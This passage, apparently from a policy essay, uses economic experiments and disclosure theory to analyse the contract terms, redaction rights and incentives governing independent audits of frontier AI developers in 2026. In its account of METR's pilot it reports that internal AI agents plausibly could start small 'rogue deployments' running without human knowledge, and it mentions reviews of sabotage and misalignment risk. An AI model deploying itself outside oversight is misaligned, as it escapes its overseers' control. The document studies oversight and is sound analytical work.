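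The effect was larger in a companion study, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (Fehr, Zehnder and Hart, 2009), in which buyers saw the computer's price before choosing a type of contract. Sellers shaded in 33% of rigid contracts, and rigid contracts lost their profit advantage. By the end, buyers chose them only 9% of the time. A buyer who locks in a price already known to be low is plainly responsible for it, while one who chooses before an auction can blame the market.

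In this respect an access agreement resembles the companion study more than the auction. A developer that proposes a fixed term of two weeks knows how short it is, and auditors do not bid in an open market. A rigid clause may therefore prevent less resentment in an audit than it did in the main experiment. Open bidding could make the terms seem fairer, but it could also drive them down to the least any auditor would accept, as the auctions drove the price down to almost 35.

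### The rerun at Clausthal

In *To Choose or Not to Choose* (2012), Erlei and Reinhold repeated the experiment with 80 students at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. They doubted that sellers would forgive a buyer for choosing the contract that paid them less. Buyers chose the type of contract in half of the sessions, as in Zurich, and the experimenters assigned it in the other half. An auction set the price in all sessions. The table compares how often sellers shaded when the cost was low.

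| Experiment | Rigid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, auction sets the price | 6% | 25% |
| Zurich, computer sets the price after the buyer's choice | 16% | 22% |
| Zurich, computer sets the price before the buyer's choice | 33% | 25% |
| Clausthal, buyer chooses the type | 32% | 33% |
| Clausthal, experimenters assign the type | 15% | 22% |

When buyers chose the contract type, the gap between rigid and flexible contracts almost disappeared. Erlei and Reinhold think this happened because sellers punished buyers for choosing rigid contracts, and because buyers who chose flexible ones led sellers to expect generosity and then disappointed them. Sellers' questionnaire answers fit the second explanation. To refrain from shading under a flexible contract, sellers wanted about 20 points above the auction price if buyers had chosen the type and 11 if the experimenters had assigned it.

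The theory still received some support. Sellers earned more under flexible contracts, which should have made them less inclined to shade. After controlling for price, Erlei and Reinhold found more shading under flexible than rigid contracts, though this effect was no larger than the effects of who chose the contract.

It is unclear why the Clausthal results differ so much from those in Zurich. More than three-quarters of the Clausthal students were in fields such as business administration or industrial engineering, and they received different instructions. They also did not see the average profits from each type of contract, which Zurich buyers saw after every round. Each version had only 20 sellers. The Zurich team later added sessions to its data and still found 6% shading under rigid contracts and 23% under flexible ones, so the original result is stable there but may not hold elsewhere.

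Sellers at Clausthal shaded less under both rigid and flexible contracts when no participant had chosen the contract. This suggests a use for standard terms. If a regulator or an industry body wrote the default clauses, an auditor would have less reason to blame the developer for a short term, and a developer would raise fewer hopes by offering an open-ended one.

### Promises and changes after signing

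Business partners often make informal promises and change their contracts later. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder added each of these separately to the Zurich experiment in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015).

In one version, a buyer who chose a flexible contract could announce a non-binding price for a low cost and for a high cost. When the cost was low, shading under flexible contracts fell from 23% to 12%. Buyers chose flexible contracts 70% of the time, up from 52%, but earned no more from them than from rigid ones. Some buyers promised a high price and then paid a low one, and sellers punished them for it.

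A developer could make a similar announcement at signing, for example that it expects to allow four days normally and eight after an incident. This would take little effort and might prevent some resentment, provided the developer keeps its word.

In the other version, the buyer could replace the contract without the seller's consent after learning the cost. When a rigid contract made trade impossible, buyers raised the price 80% of the time, and sellers then shaded about as often as under flexible contracts (15% compared with 17%). When the cost was low, shading under rigid contracts stayed at 6%, although sellers knew that the buyer could have raised the price. Buyers earned an average of 85.4 points from rigid contracts and 80.8 from flexible ones.

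This is encouraging for a fixed audit term that the developer extends when necessary. Hart and Moore worried that a concession in one situation would lead people to expect it in others, and these sellers showed no sign of that. However, the sellers met new partners every round, so the experiment does not show whether an auditor that deals with the same developer for years would come to expect extensions.

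Sellers reacted very differently when a buyer used the power to cut the agreed price, and shaded in more than half of those cases. Buyers made such cuts in only 4% to 6% of contracts when the cost was low, but they had little to gain because the auctions had already pushed prices close to the minimum of 35. A developer that wants to end an audit early after a damaging discovery could gain much more.

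A written contract can also restrain a party that could exploit a change in circumstances. In Bartling and Schmidt's *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), buyers could find after signing that they needed a different delivery time, and sellers could demand extra money for it. These sellers asked for mark-ups 45% lower than sellers who had equal bargaining power but no earlier contract. By analogy, an access agreement may discourage hold-up even where the developer could legally insist on new terms.

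Most of this evidence comes from students, but Fehr and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Iyer and Schoar (2012), who ordered custom-made pens from wholesalers and then tried to renegotiate the price. Many wholesalers refused to accept less, even when this meant losing a valuable sale.

### Conversation

Free conversation helped flexible contracts more than one-line announcements did. *Let's Talk* (Brandts, Charness and Ellman, 2016) studied buyers and sellers who had not competed for their contracts. When the two sides could not communicate, rigid contracts were more common and more profitable for both. This conflicts with the Zurich finding that rigid contracts lose their advantage without competition, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

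When buyers and sellers could write freely to each other, flexible contracts became much more common and earned considerably more for both sides. Brandts and colleagues ran control sessions to rule out that friendlier buyers had simply picked flexible contracts, and found a similar shift. Structured price announcements, like those in Zurich, had a weaker effect. Open conversation may work better because it lets people become friendly and makes their promises more believable.

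Auditors and the developer's staff have many chances to talk during an audit, especially when the auditor works in the developer's offices. Flexible clauses may therefore cause less trouble in an embedded assessment than in a remote one, though a rule that lets auditors speak only to approved employees could remove some of this benefit. But friendliness, like a written duty of loyalty, could make the auditor's report less critical.

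### How far the results carry to audits

The roles in the experiments do not exactly match those in an audit. In the Zurich design, the buyer chose within the range and only the seller could shade. If an agreement allows two to ten days and the developer picks the number, the developer is in the buyer's position and the auditor in the seller's, so the experiment is most informative about shading by auditors. It is more informative about shading by developers, who control the evidence, when the agreement lets the auditor pick.

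In the experiments, a higher price benefited the seller exactly as much as it cost the buyer, and both could see these amounts. An extra day of access has no such fixed value. It may help the developer too, if the auditor finds a fault the developer can repair, and the auditor can only guess how much staff time or secrecy the developer would lose. Erlei and Reinhold note that in many experiments, people who know little about their partners' payoffs behave more as standard theory predicts. This would mean less shading in audits than in the laboratory.

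In the experiments, shading took one click, cost the seller 5 points and the buyer 40, and was immediately visible to the buyer. A developer's employee may be able to shade without losing anything personally, and the auditor may never notice. Sellers in the experiments also had no continuing relationship with the buyer to protect, whereas most auditors and developers expect to deal with each other again. Shading could therefore be more or less common in audits than it was in the experiments.

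The largest difference between the experiments and audits is that shading in the laboratory hurt only the buyer, who had chosen the contract and could choose another next time, whereas much of the loss from a poor audit falls on the public. Suppose, for illustration, that each trade in the main Zurich experiment were an audit worth 100 to the public at normal quality, 50 if one side shaded, and nothing if it did not take place. At the shading rates in that experiment, a rigid contract would be worth 77.6 to the public on average and a flexible one 87, because the flexible contract never prevents an audit. The buyers were nevertheless moving towards rigid contracts.

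At the same rates, flexible contracts are better for the public if a shaded, or half-hearted, audit is worth more than about 6. If such an audit falsely reassures people, it could be worth less than nothing, and then the rigid contract is better.

### A test in real audits

Auditors could log every request for access or information, with the date of the reply, whether it was complete, and the reason for any refusal. Researchers could then compare response times and refusals across agreements with different clauses. But there are few agreements to compare, and cooperative developers may be more willing to accept flexible clauses, so faster replies under those clauses might not be caused by them.

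A better test would vary the clause at random within one audit. For example, the parties could divide the work into small tasks, such as examining one monitoring system, and toss a coin to give each task either a fixed five hours of staff time or a range of two to eight hours from which the auditor chooses. The auditor would aim to average five hours on the tasks with a range, so that staff give up the same time in both groups. If the theory holds, employees would answer more slowly, refuse more requests and leave more gaps under the range, which the auditor could measure by sampling the records at random.

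If staff fell short on 6% of requests under fixed allowances and 25% under ranges, as in the main Zurich experiment, a test would need about 56 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 15% and 22%, as with assigned contracts at Clausthal, it would need about 480 of each. Both numbers would be higher in practice because replies from the same engineer tend to be alike. One audit might produce enough requests to detect the larger difference, but probably not the smaller one.

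Employees who know they are being timed may also reply faster than usual. A developer may not want to publish its refusals. Another laboratory experiment, with engineers and professional auditors instead of students, would be cheaper. The same pairs could work together for several rounds, and a third participant with no say over the contract would lose money whenever one of them shaded.

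## What reaches the public

An auditor that logs every refused request learns how well a developer cooperates, but customers, regulators and voters learn this only if the agreement lets the auditor tell them. Publication terms also affect the developer's conduct, because refusing a request is less attractive when outsiders will hear about it.

### From a veto to a courtesy copy

The strictest publication term lets the developer approve or block the whole report. Anthropic uses this term in the first of its three tiers, which includes SecureBio. It told Reuters that it also reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. METR, a much older partner, worked under the same term for a review it published in October 2026. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of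 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes to wording and method after hearing its comments but kept all of their conclusions.

A looser term lets the auditor write the text but lets the developer decide which non-public facts may appear in it. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November on this basis. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share any of its results about OpenAI's internal-only models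 with the public.

If a contract defines "confidential" as everything the public does not already know, the developer could remove nearly all of the auditor's evidence and leave only the conclusions. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing number is usually confidential too, so OpenAI would have a permitted reason to remove it. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

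In Anthropic's second and third tiers, the company has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the passage contained. An outsider could settle a dispute over whether a redaction fits the categories by comparing the passage with the list, but a dispute over the developer's motive is much harder to settle.

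Under the loosest term, the company only gets notice before publication. In its *Frontier Risk Report* pilot, METR sent the four companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. They could point out errors but had no right to approve the text. But they had already approved the non-public facts that METR would use, so the pilot combined two of these terms.

| What the developer can do | Where this applies | What the auditor can tell readers |
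|---|---|---|
| Veto the report or redact any part | Anthropic's first tier; METR's October review | In METR's case, that the veto existed and Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Remove any non-public fact | METR's November review; METR's pilot | Whether its conclusions depended on what is missing |
| Ask for confidential material to come out, but not because it is unfavourable | Apollo at OpenAI | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
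| Require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Anthropic's second and third tiers | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Comment on a draft | The final text of METR's pilot report | Not applicable |

The strictness of a contract term does not predict how much a developer will use it. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review and removed nothing, but it used its weaker power over the November review heavily. An unused veto may still influence a report if the authors leave out passages they expect the developer to object to, and nobody outside the two organisations would be able to tell.

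### What employees tell the auditor

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors have a process for getting statements from it about things they have learned informally.

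There are good reasons for such a rule. An employee may be mistaken or know only what one team does, so a report that repeats a passing remark could mislead people. The company would also find it harder to disown its own attestation than an engineer's statement. Staff may talk more openly if they know their words will not go straight into a public report.

To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard from employees. Because Apollo talks mainly to employees on a list OpenAI has approved, managers may be able to guess who said it. An employee who foresees this may say nothing. thezvi adds that OpenAI's recent firing of three safety researchers could make staff more cautious, whether or not it was justified.

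A refusal to attest is also hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the awkward things employees say are true, and that OpenAI declines to confirm half of the true statements and all of the false ones. Of every 100 statements, it would decline to confirm 30 true ones and 40 false ones. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined should therefore lower the probability that the statement is true from 60% to 43%. The refusal makes OpenAI look better, because an honest company would also refuse to confirm a false statement.

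The agreement could fix this by requiring the developer to confirm the statement, deny it, or explicitly decline to answer. If the developer denied every false statement in the example, any statement it declined to answer would be true. A false denial would be a lie on the record, which is riskier for a company than silence.

Published attestations help outsiders more than unpublished ones. During its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust both Anthropic and METR.

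### The negotiations of October 2026

Before these agreements, the companies had promised evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved by 8 October. A week later Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

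Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Neither reply fully contradicts the account. Anthropic's doesn't rule out that it sought control in some discussions, and it confirmed that it wants to approve the reports of new evaluators. OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still decide which evidence appears in it. Reuters also saw a contract of a type that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But the sources were anonymous and described private, ongoing talks, and companies often open a negotiation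 by asking for more than they expect to get.

No outside rule settled what had to be made public. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed: control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for reporting findings either.

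### Why silence can give a developer away

Economic theory offers a reason to think publication terms might not matter much. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality has trouble hiding it, because buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent. If this held for AI audits, developers would agree to publish the results without any clause requiring it.

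In an invented example, four developers have risk levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. Each knows its own level, and the public knows only that there is one developer at each level. An auditor asks every developer for permission to publish its risk level. A developer may refuse but cannot lie, and it wants the public to think its risk is as low as possible.

If all four refused to publish, the public would estimate each one's risk at the average, 2.5. The developers with risks 1 and 2 would therefore gain by publishing. Once they did, the public would estimate the remaining two at 3.5, so the developer with risk 3 would gain by publishing too. The developer with risk 4 would then gain nothing by staying silent, because everybody could work out its risk.

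The result depends on the public knowing that the silent developer refused. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that the argument fails if a firm might be silent because it has nothing to disclose, since investors cannot tell such a firm from one that is hiding bad news.

To see the effect, suppose there is an even chance for each developer that no auditor ever asks it, and that the public cannot tell who was asked. The developers with risks 1 and 2 still publish when an auditor asks them, but are silent the other half of the time. If the developers with risks 3 and 4 are always silent, the average risk of a silent developer is:

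(½ × 1 + ½ × 2 + 3 + 4) / (½ + ½ + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.8

The public puts a silent developer's risk at 2.8. This is less than 3, so both of the riskier developers do better by staying silent. The safest developer is worse off if no auditor asks it, because the public then puts its risk at 2.8 instead of 1. Safe developers therefore have a reason to want auditors to publish lists of the companies they have invited.

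Such lists could make a difference even if they were incomplete. In the example, the developer with risk 3 starts to publish once the chance that no auditor asks falls below one in three, and then only the worst developer does not publish.

Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that firms may also withhold moderately good news if disclosing it would help their competitors. Suppose again that every refusal is visible, but that publishing reveals a trade secret worth 1.2 on the same scale. Only the safest developer then publishes. The developer with risk 2 would rather let the public think its risk is 3, the average of the silent group, than give up the secret.

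The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. If readers give every silent company an average mark, the riskier developers can stay silent without being penalised. Raters who do penalise silence can lose credibility, as AI Lab Watch did with some of Google DeepMind's staff.

### The option to leave unnoticed

In its pilot, METR tested the participating companies' most capable internal models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked each to approve the non-public facts that the public report would include. A company could leave for any reason any time before giving that approval, without the public learning that it had taken part. The term "silent exit" here refers to this right. A company could apparently read its private report before deciding whether to leave.

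The four companies named in the pilot did not use the option, and the published result was not especially flattering. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

The public cannot know whether a fifth company began the pilot and left. The company with the most to hide benefits most from being able to leave unannounced. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If one of the pilot's four participants is missing from it, that company may have left after a bad private report, been too busy to take part, or not received an invitation. This is the situation in Dye's model, though applying the model here is an inference.

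Still, METR had a reason to offer companies a silent exit. If leaving would have been public, the company with the most to hide might have declined to take part, and the public wouldn't have known about that either. The silent exit gave METR at least a chance to examine that company's models and tell the company's staff about any problems. METR could have published the number of companies that left without naming them, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers might have guessed which one was missing.

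Other terms of the pilot weakened the pressure to disclose. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgment subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mention those redactions individually. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The Grossman and Milgrom argument depends on such comparisons, since a developer publishes to avoid being taken for a worse one.

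METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors often cut weak claims, but METR might have held a claim that pleased the companies to a lower standard. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

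METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. It also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

### Reporting on evidence that readers cannot see

An auditor that cannot publish a piece of evidence may still be able to tell readers whether it is reassuring. METR did this in its October review of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked from the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

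Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Readers who saw only the public version would have had no way to know that their confidence in the monitoring was too high.

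The review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal report, without the access that METR's embedded team has since received. The public mainly learned which way the hidden evidence pointed, and this revealed no trade secret.

METR has also helped readers interpret gaps in other ways. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them. It also tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Such marks let readers separate claims anyone can check from those that rest on METR's word.

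Publication can also lead a developer to correct its own account. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report, and released both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the planned changes, with an appendix on how they differed. With only the updated version, readers would not have known how much the criticism had achieved.

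### When the secret is the evidence

Redactions do most damage when the information that would help a competitor is also what outsiders need to judge the risk. This happened with METR's work on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which METR published in November alongside its review of the August risk report. The speed of research matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

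METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

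Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Readers therefore know the conclusion but cannot check the part of the argument about what will happen next.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

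The roadmap argument is serious because it concerns the public's safety as well as Anthropic's profits. But the same redaction serves both purposes, and the company that profits from it decides whether it is necessary. METR saw the redacted passages and could say whether the safety reason justified each cut, and its embedded team now has an explicit right to do that. A second auditor could also read the unredacted report and publish only whether it agrees.

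Sharing information with more people makes a leak more likely. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from that team because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason, after internal approval.

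### Guarded staff and tests that nobody runs

Strong publication rights also have drawbacks for safety. When employees censor themselves around an auditor, their colleagues lose information too, so an engineer who could have fixed a problem might never hear about it.

A developer may also avoid looking for problems. In another invented example, a model has a hidden flaw with probability 0.3, and a cheap internal test would reveal it. Finding and fixing the flaw would save the developer 40 in losses from later incidents. If the auditor can read and publish the test results, the bad publicity would cost the developer 50. The test is then worth 0.3 × (40 − 50) = −3 to the developer, so the developer does not run it. Without publication, the test would be worth 12.

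The developer's ignorance also gives it the innocent reason for silence that Dye described. It can truthfully say that it knows of no flaw.

A short delay before publication could help by giving the developer time to fix the flaw. If the loss from publicity is then only 25, running the test is worth 4.5. Security researchers often similarly give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. The delay needs a firm limit, because a developer could otherwise postpone publication by never finishing the repair. METR's own proposals in October included timely publication.

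The auditor could also report which standard tests the developer has not run. If the developer would lose 5 in confidence from such a report and 3 from running the test, it does better to run the test, even if the results are published immediately. The parties would need a list of expected tests, which they could agree on at signing, and the auditor would have to be free to publish which tests are missing as well as the results.

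## Competition among auditors and who chooses them

A developer that wants to hide from the public which tests it skipped can look for an auditor who will not mention the omissions. Its chance of finding one depends on how many auditors want the work and who chooses among them.

Auditors that compete for work have a reason to build better tools, finish sooner and charge less, and two teams with different methods may find different faults. But the developer is both the customer and the subject of the audit, so it may prefer the auditor that asks for the least access or writes the gentlest reports. Auditors that want to be chosen may therefore ask for less access or soften their reports.

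Letting developers choose their auditors freely can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by mistake. A developer that commissions three audits and publishes only the best result gets a pass with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five audits, the probability is 67%. This misleads the public only if the other audits stay secret, which confidentiality terms or an unannounced end to the engagement can ensure.

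### Repeat business

The hope of being chosen again can also make an auditor work less hard. In another invented example, a thorough search costs the auditor 1 and raises its chance of finding a serious flaw from 0.2 to 0.6. Finding the flaw improves the auditor's public standing by 10. But with probability *d* the embarrassed developer then switches to a rival, and the auditor loses future work worth 20. The thorough search is worth:

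0.4 × (10 − 20*d*) − 1

If the developer has few other auditors to choose from and *d* is 0.25, a thorough search is worth 1 to the auditor, so the auditor does it. If there are many rivals and *d* is 0.75, a thorough search is worth −3, so the auditor does a superficial one. If future work is worth 40 instead of 20, the auditor stops searching thoroughly even when *d* is only 0.25.

An auditor can run fewer tests and truthfully report that they found nothing serious, and readers cannot tell how thoroughly it looked.

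The prospect of future business would encourage accuracy if the people who rely on the report awarded that business, because they want accurate findings. In many industries, auditors serve both the readers, who judge their reputation, and the audited company, which pays them. Which group influences auditors more is an empirical question, and credit ratings are a good place to study it.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

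A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors read ratings for free, and borrowers have paid for most of them since the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it hard to charge investors. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which let them separate its effect from trends that affected every industry.

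The older agencies' ratings went up where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share came with a one-step better rating for roughly one firm in five. The ratings also became less informative, explaining less of the difference in firms' borrowing costs and predicting defaults less well. Firms with a poor rating from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

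Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains this. A rating agency tries to be accurate because a good reputation brings profitable business later, and competition reduces those profits. Defaults are rare and may come ten years after the rating, so a careless agency loses its reputation slowly. Serious AI incidents are also rare, so an auditor's mistake could stay hidden for a long time.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. Against this, Becker and Milbourn found that its growth did not follow an industry's borrowing or profits, and that accounting figures predicted defaults no worse where Fitch was strong. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The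 evidence on government debt is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose after Fitch gained share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share.

Competition has improved some other kinds of assessment. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found it improved the work of stock analysts, whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong and who are not paid by the firms they analyse. They also cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. The case against competition is therefore strongest where the audited firm pays and mistakes take years to show, as in most AI audits.

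### Shopping for a rating

Companies that issue ordinary bonds have little chance to shop for a good rating, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays. The agencies can do this from public accounts. But they need the issuer's private data to rate a structured product, such as a bundle of mortgages, so the issuer can avoid a rating by withholding the data.

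Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled shopping for credit ratings. In Becker and Milbourn's summary of the theory, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, and extra competition makes the inflation worse. A related model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp predicts more shopping as the rated products get more complex.

An AI audit resembles the rating of a structured product, although applying economic models of ratings to AI audits is an inference. An auditor can do little without the developer's evidence, AI models are extremely complex, and most readers do not know what access the auditor had. A safety organisation can publish an unsolicited opinion on a released chatbot, but not on an internal model it has never seen.

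### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an audit firm gained by being known as lenient, even though the regulator certified auditors, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify firms that filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

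The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well its readings matched the repeat readings.

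The results under the old system were largely made up. Near the end of the trial, auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. Repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

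The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings do little if auditors can still win work through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover honest measurement.

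The Gujarat regulator punished plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. AI audits lack this kind of enforcement, and if nobody acts on a report, a more truthful one may not change what the developer does. Smoke measurements are also fairly easy for a second team to repeat. Some AI tests are just as repeatable, such as running the same prompts on the same checkpoint, but a judgment about whether training encouraged deception is not.

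### Paying auditors for the faults they find

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a model in which a government offers auditors a reward for every unsafe system they catch, but the reward fails to stop them from going easy on developers.

In one model, the government requires AI companies to use an auditor but cannot tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Auditors first choose whether to be careful. A careful audit costs 1 more than a careless one and detects unsafe development 60% of the time, while a careless audit detects nothing. The companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to develop safely, which is slower, or to cut corners and perhaps reach the market first. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is careful. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it down.

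The government can pay auditors in two ways. Under what Bova et al. call adversarial incentives, it pays a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. Under vigilant incentives, it pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back if it later learns that the auditor missed something. The table shows what the auditor earns at these values.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant pay, careful auditor | Vigilant pay, careless auditor |
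|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, a careless auditor always earns more than a careful one. A larger bounty would not help for long. With a bounty of 2.4, a careful auditor would earn 0.44 while companies were unsafe, but companies would respond by behaving safely whenever they faced a careful auditor. The auditor would then have nobody to catch and would stop investing in its tools, and the companies would become unsafe again.

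Vigilant pay rewards careful auditors when good audits are what keep companies safe. If companies are safe regardless, careless auditors earn more, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Vigilant pay also fails if the payment is smaller than the extra cost of a careful audit, and it is weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50. Putting even 20% of the money into bounties eliminated its effect.

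Bova et al. use a highly simplified model in which companies do not choose their auditors, auditors do not compete directly, and nobody colludes. The government must also be able to discover failures that auditors missed, which takes expertise of its own. Where the risk is low enough, the model treats careful audits as a drawback because they slow down useful products.

The same point holds if the reward is fame instead of money. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system could act as a bounty if auditors built their names by exposing unsafe companies. The public standing worth 10 in the repeat-business example is this kind of reward, and an auditor would lose it if developers became safer. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided the problem because auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as a dirty one.

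### The market for AI auditors in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own embedded auditors in 2026, and no government assigns or pays them. Only a handful of organisations can do the work. METR is on both companies' lists, and by October Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, according to CNA. thezvi approved of OpenAI's choices while criticising its terms, so the early picks do not seem to have been chosen for leniency.

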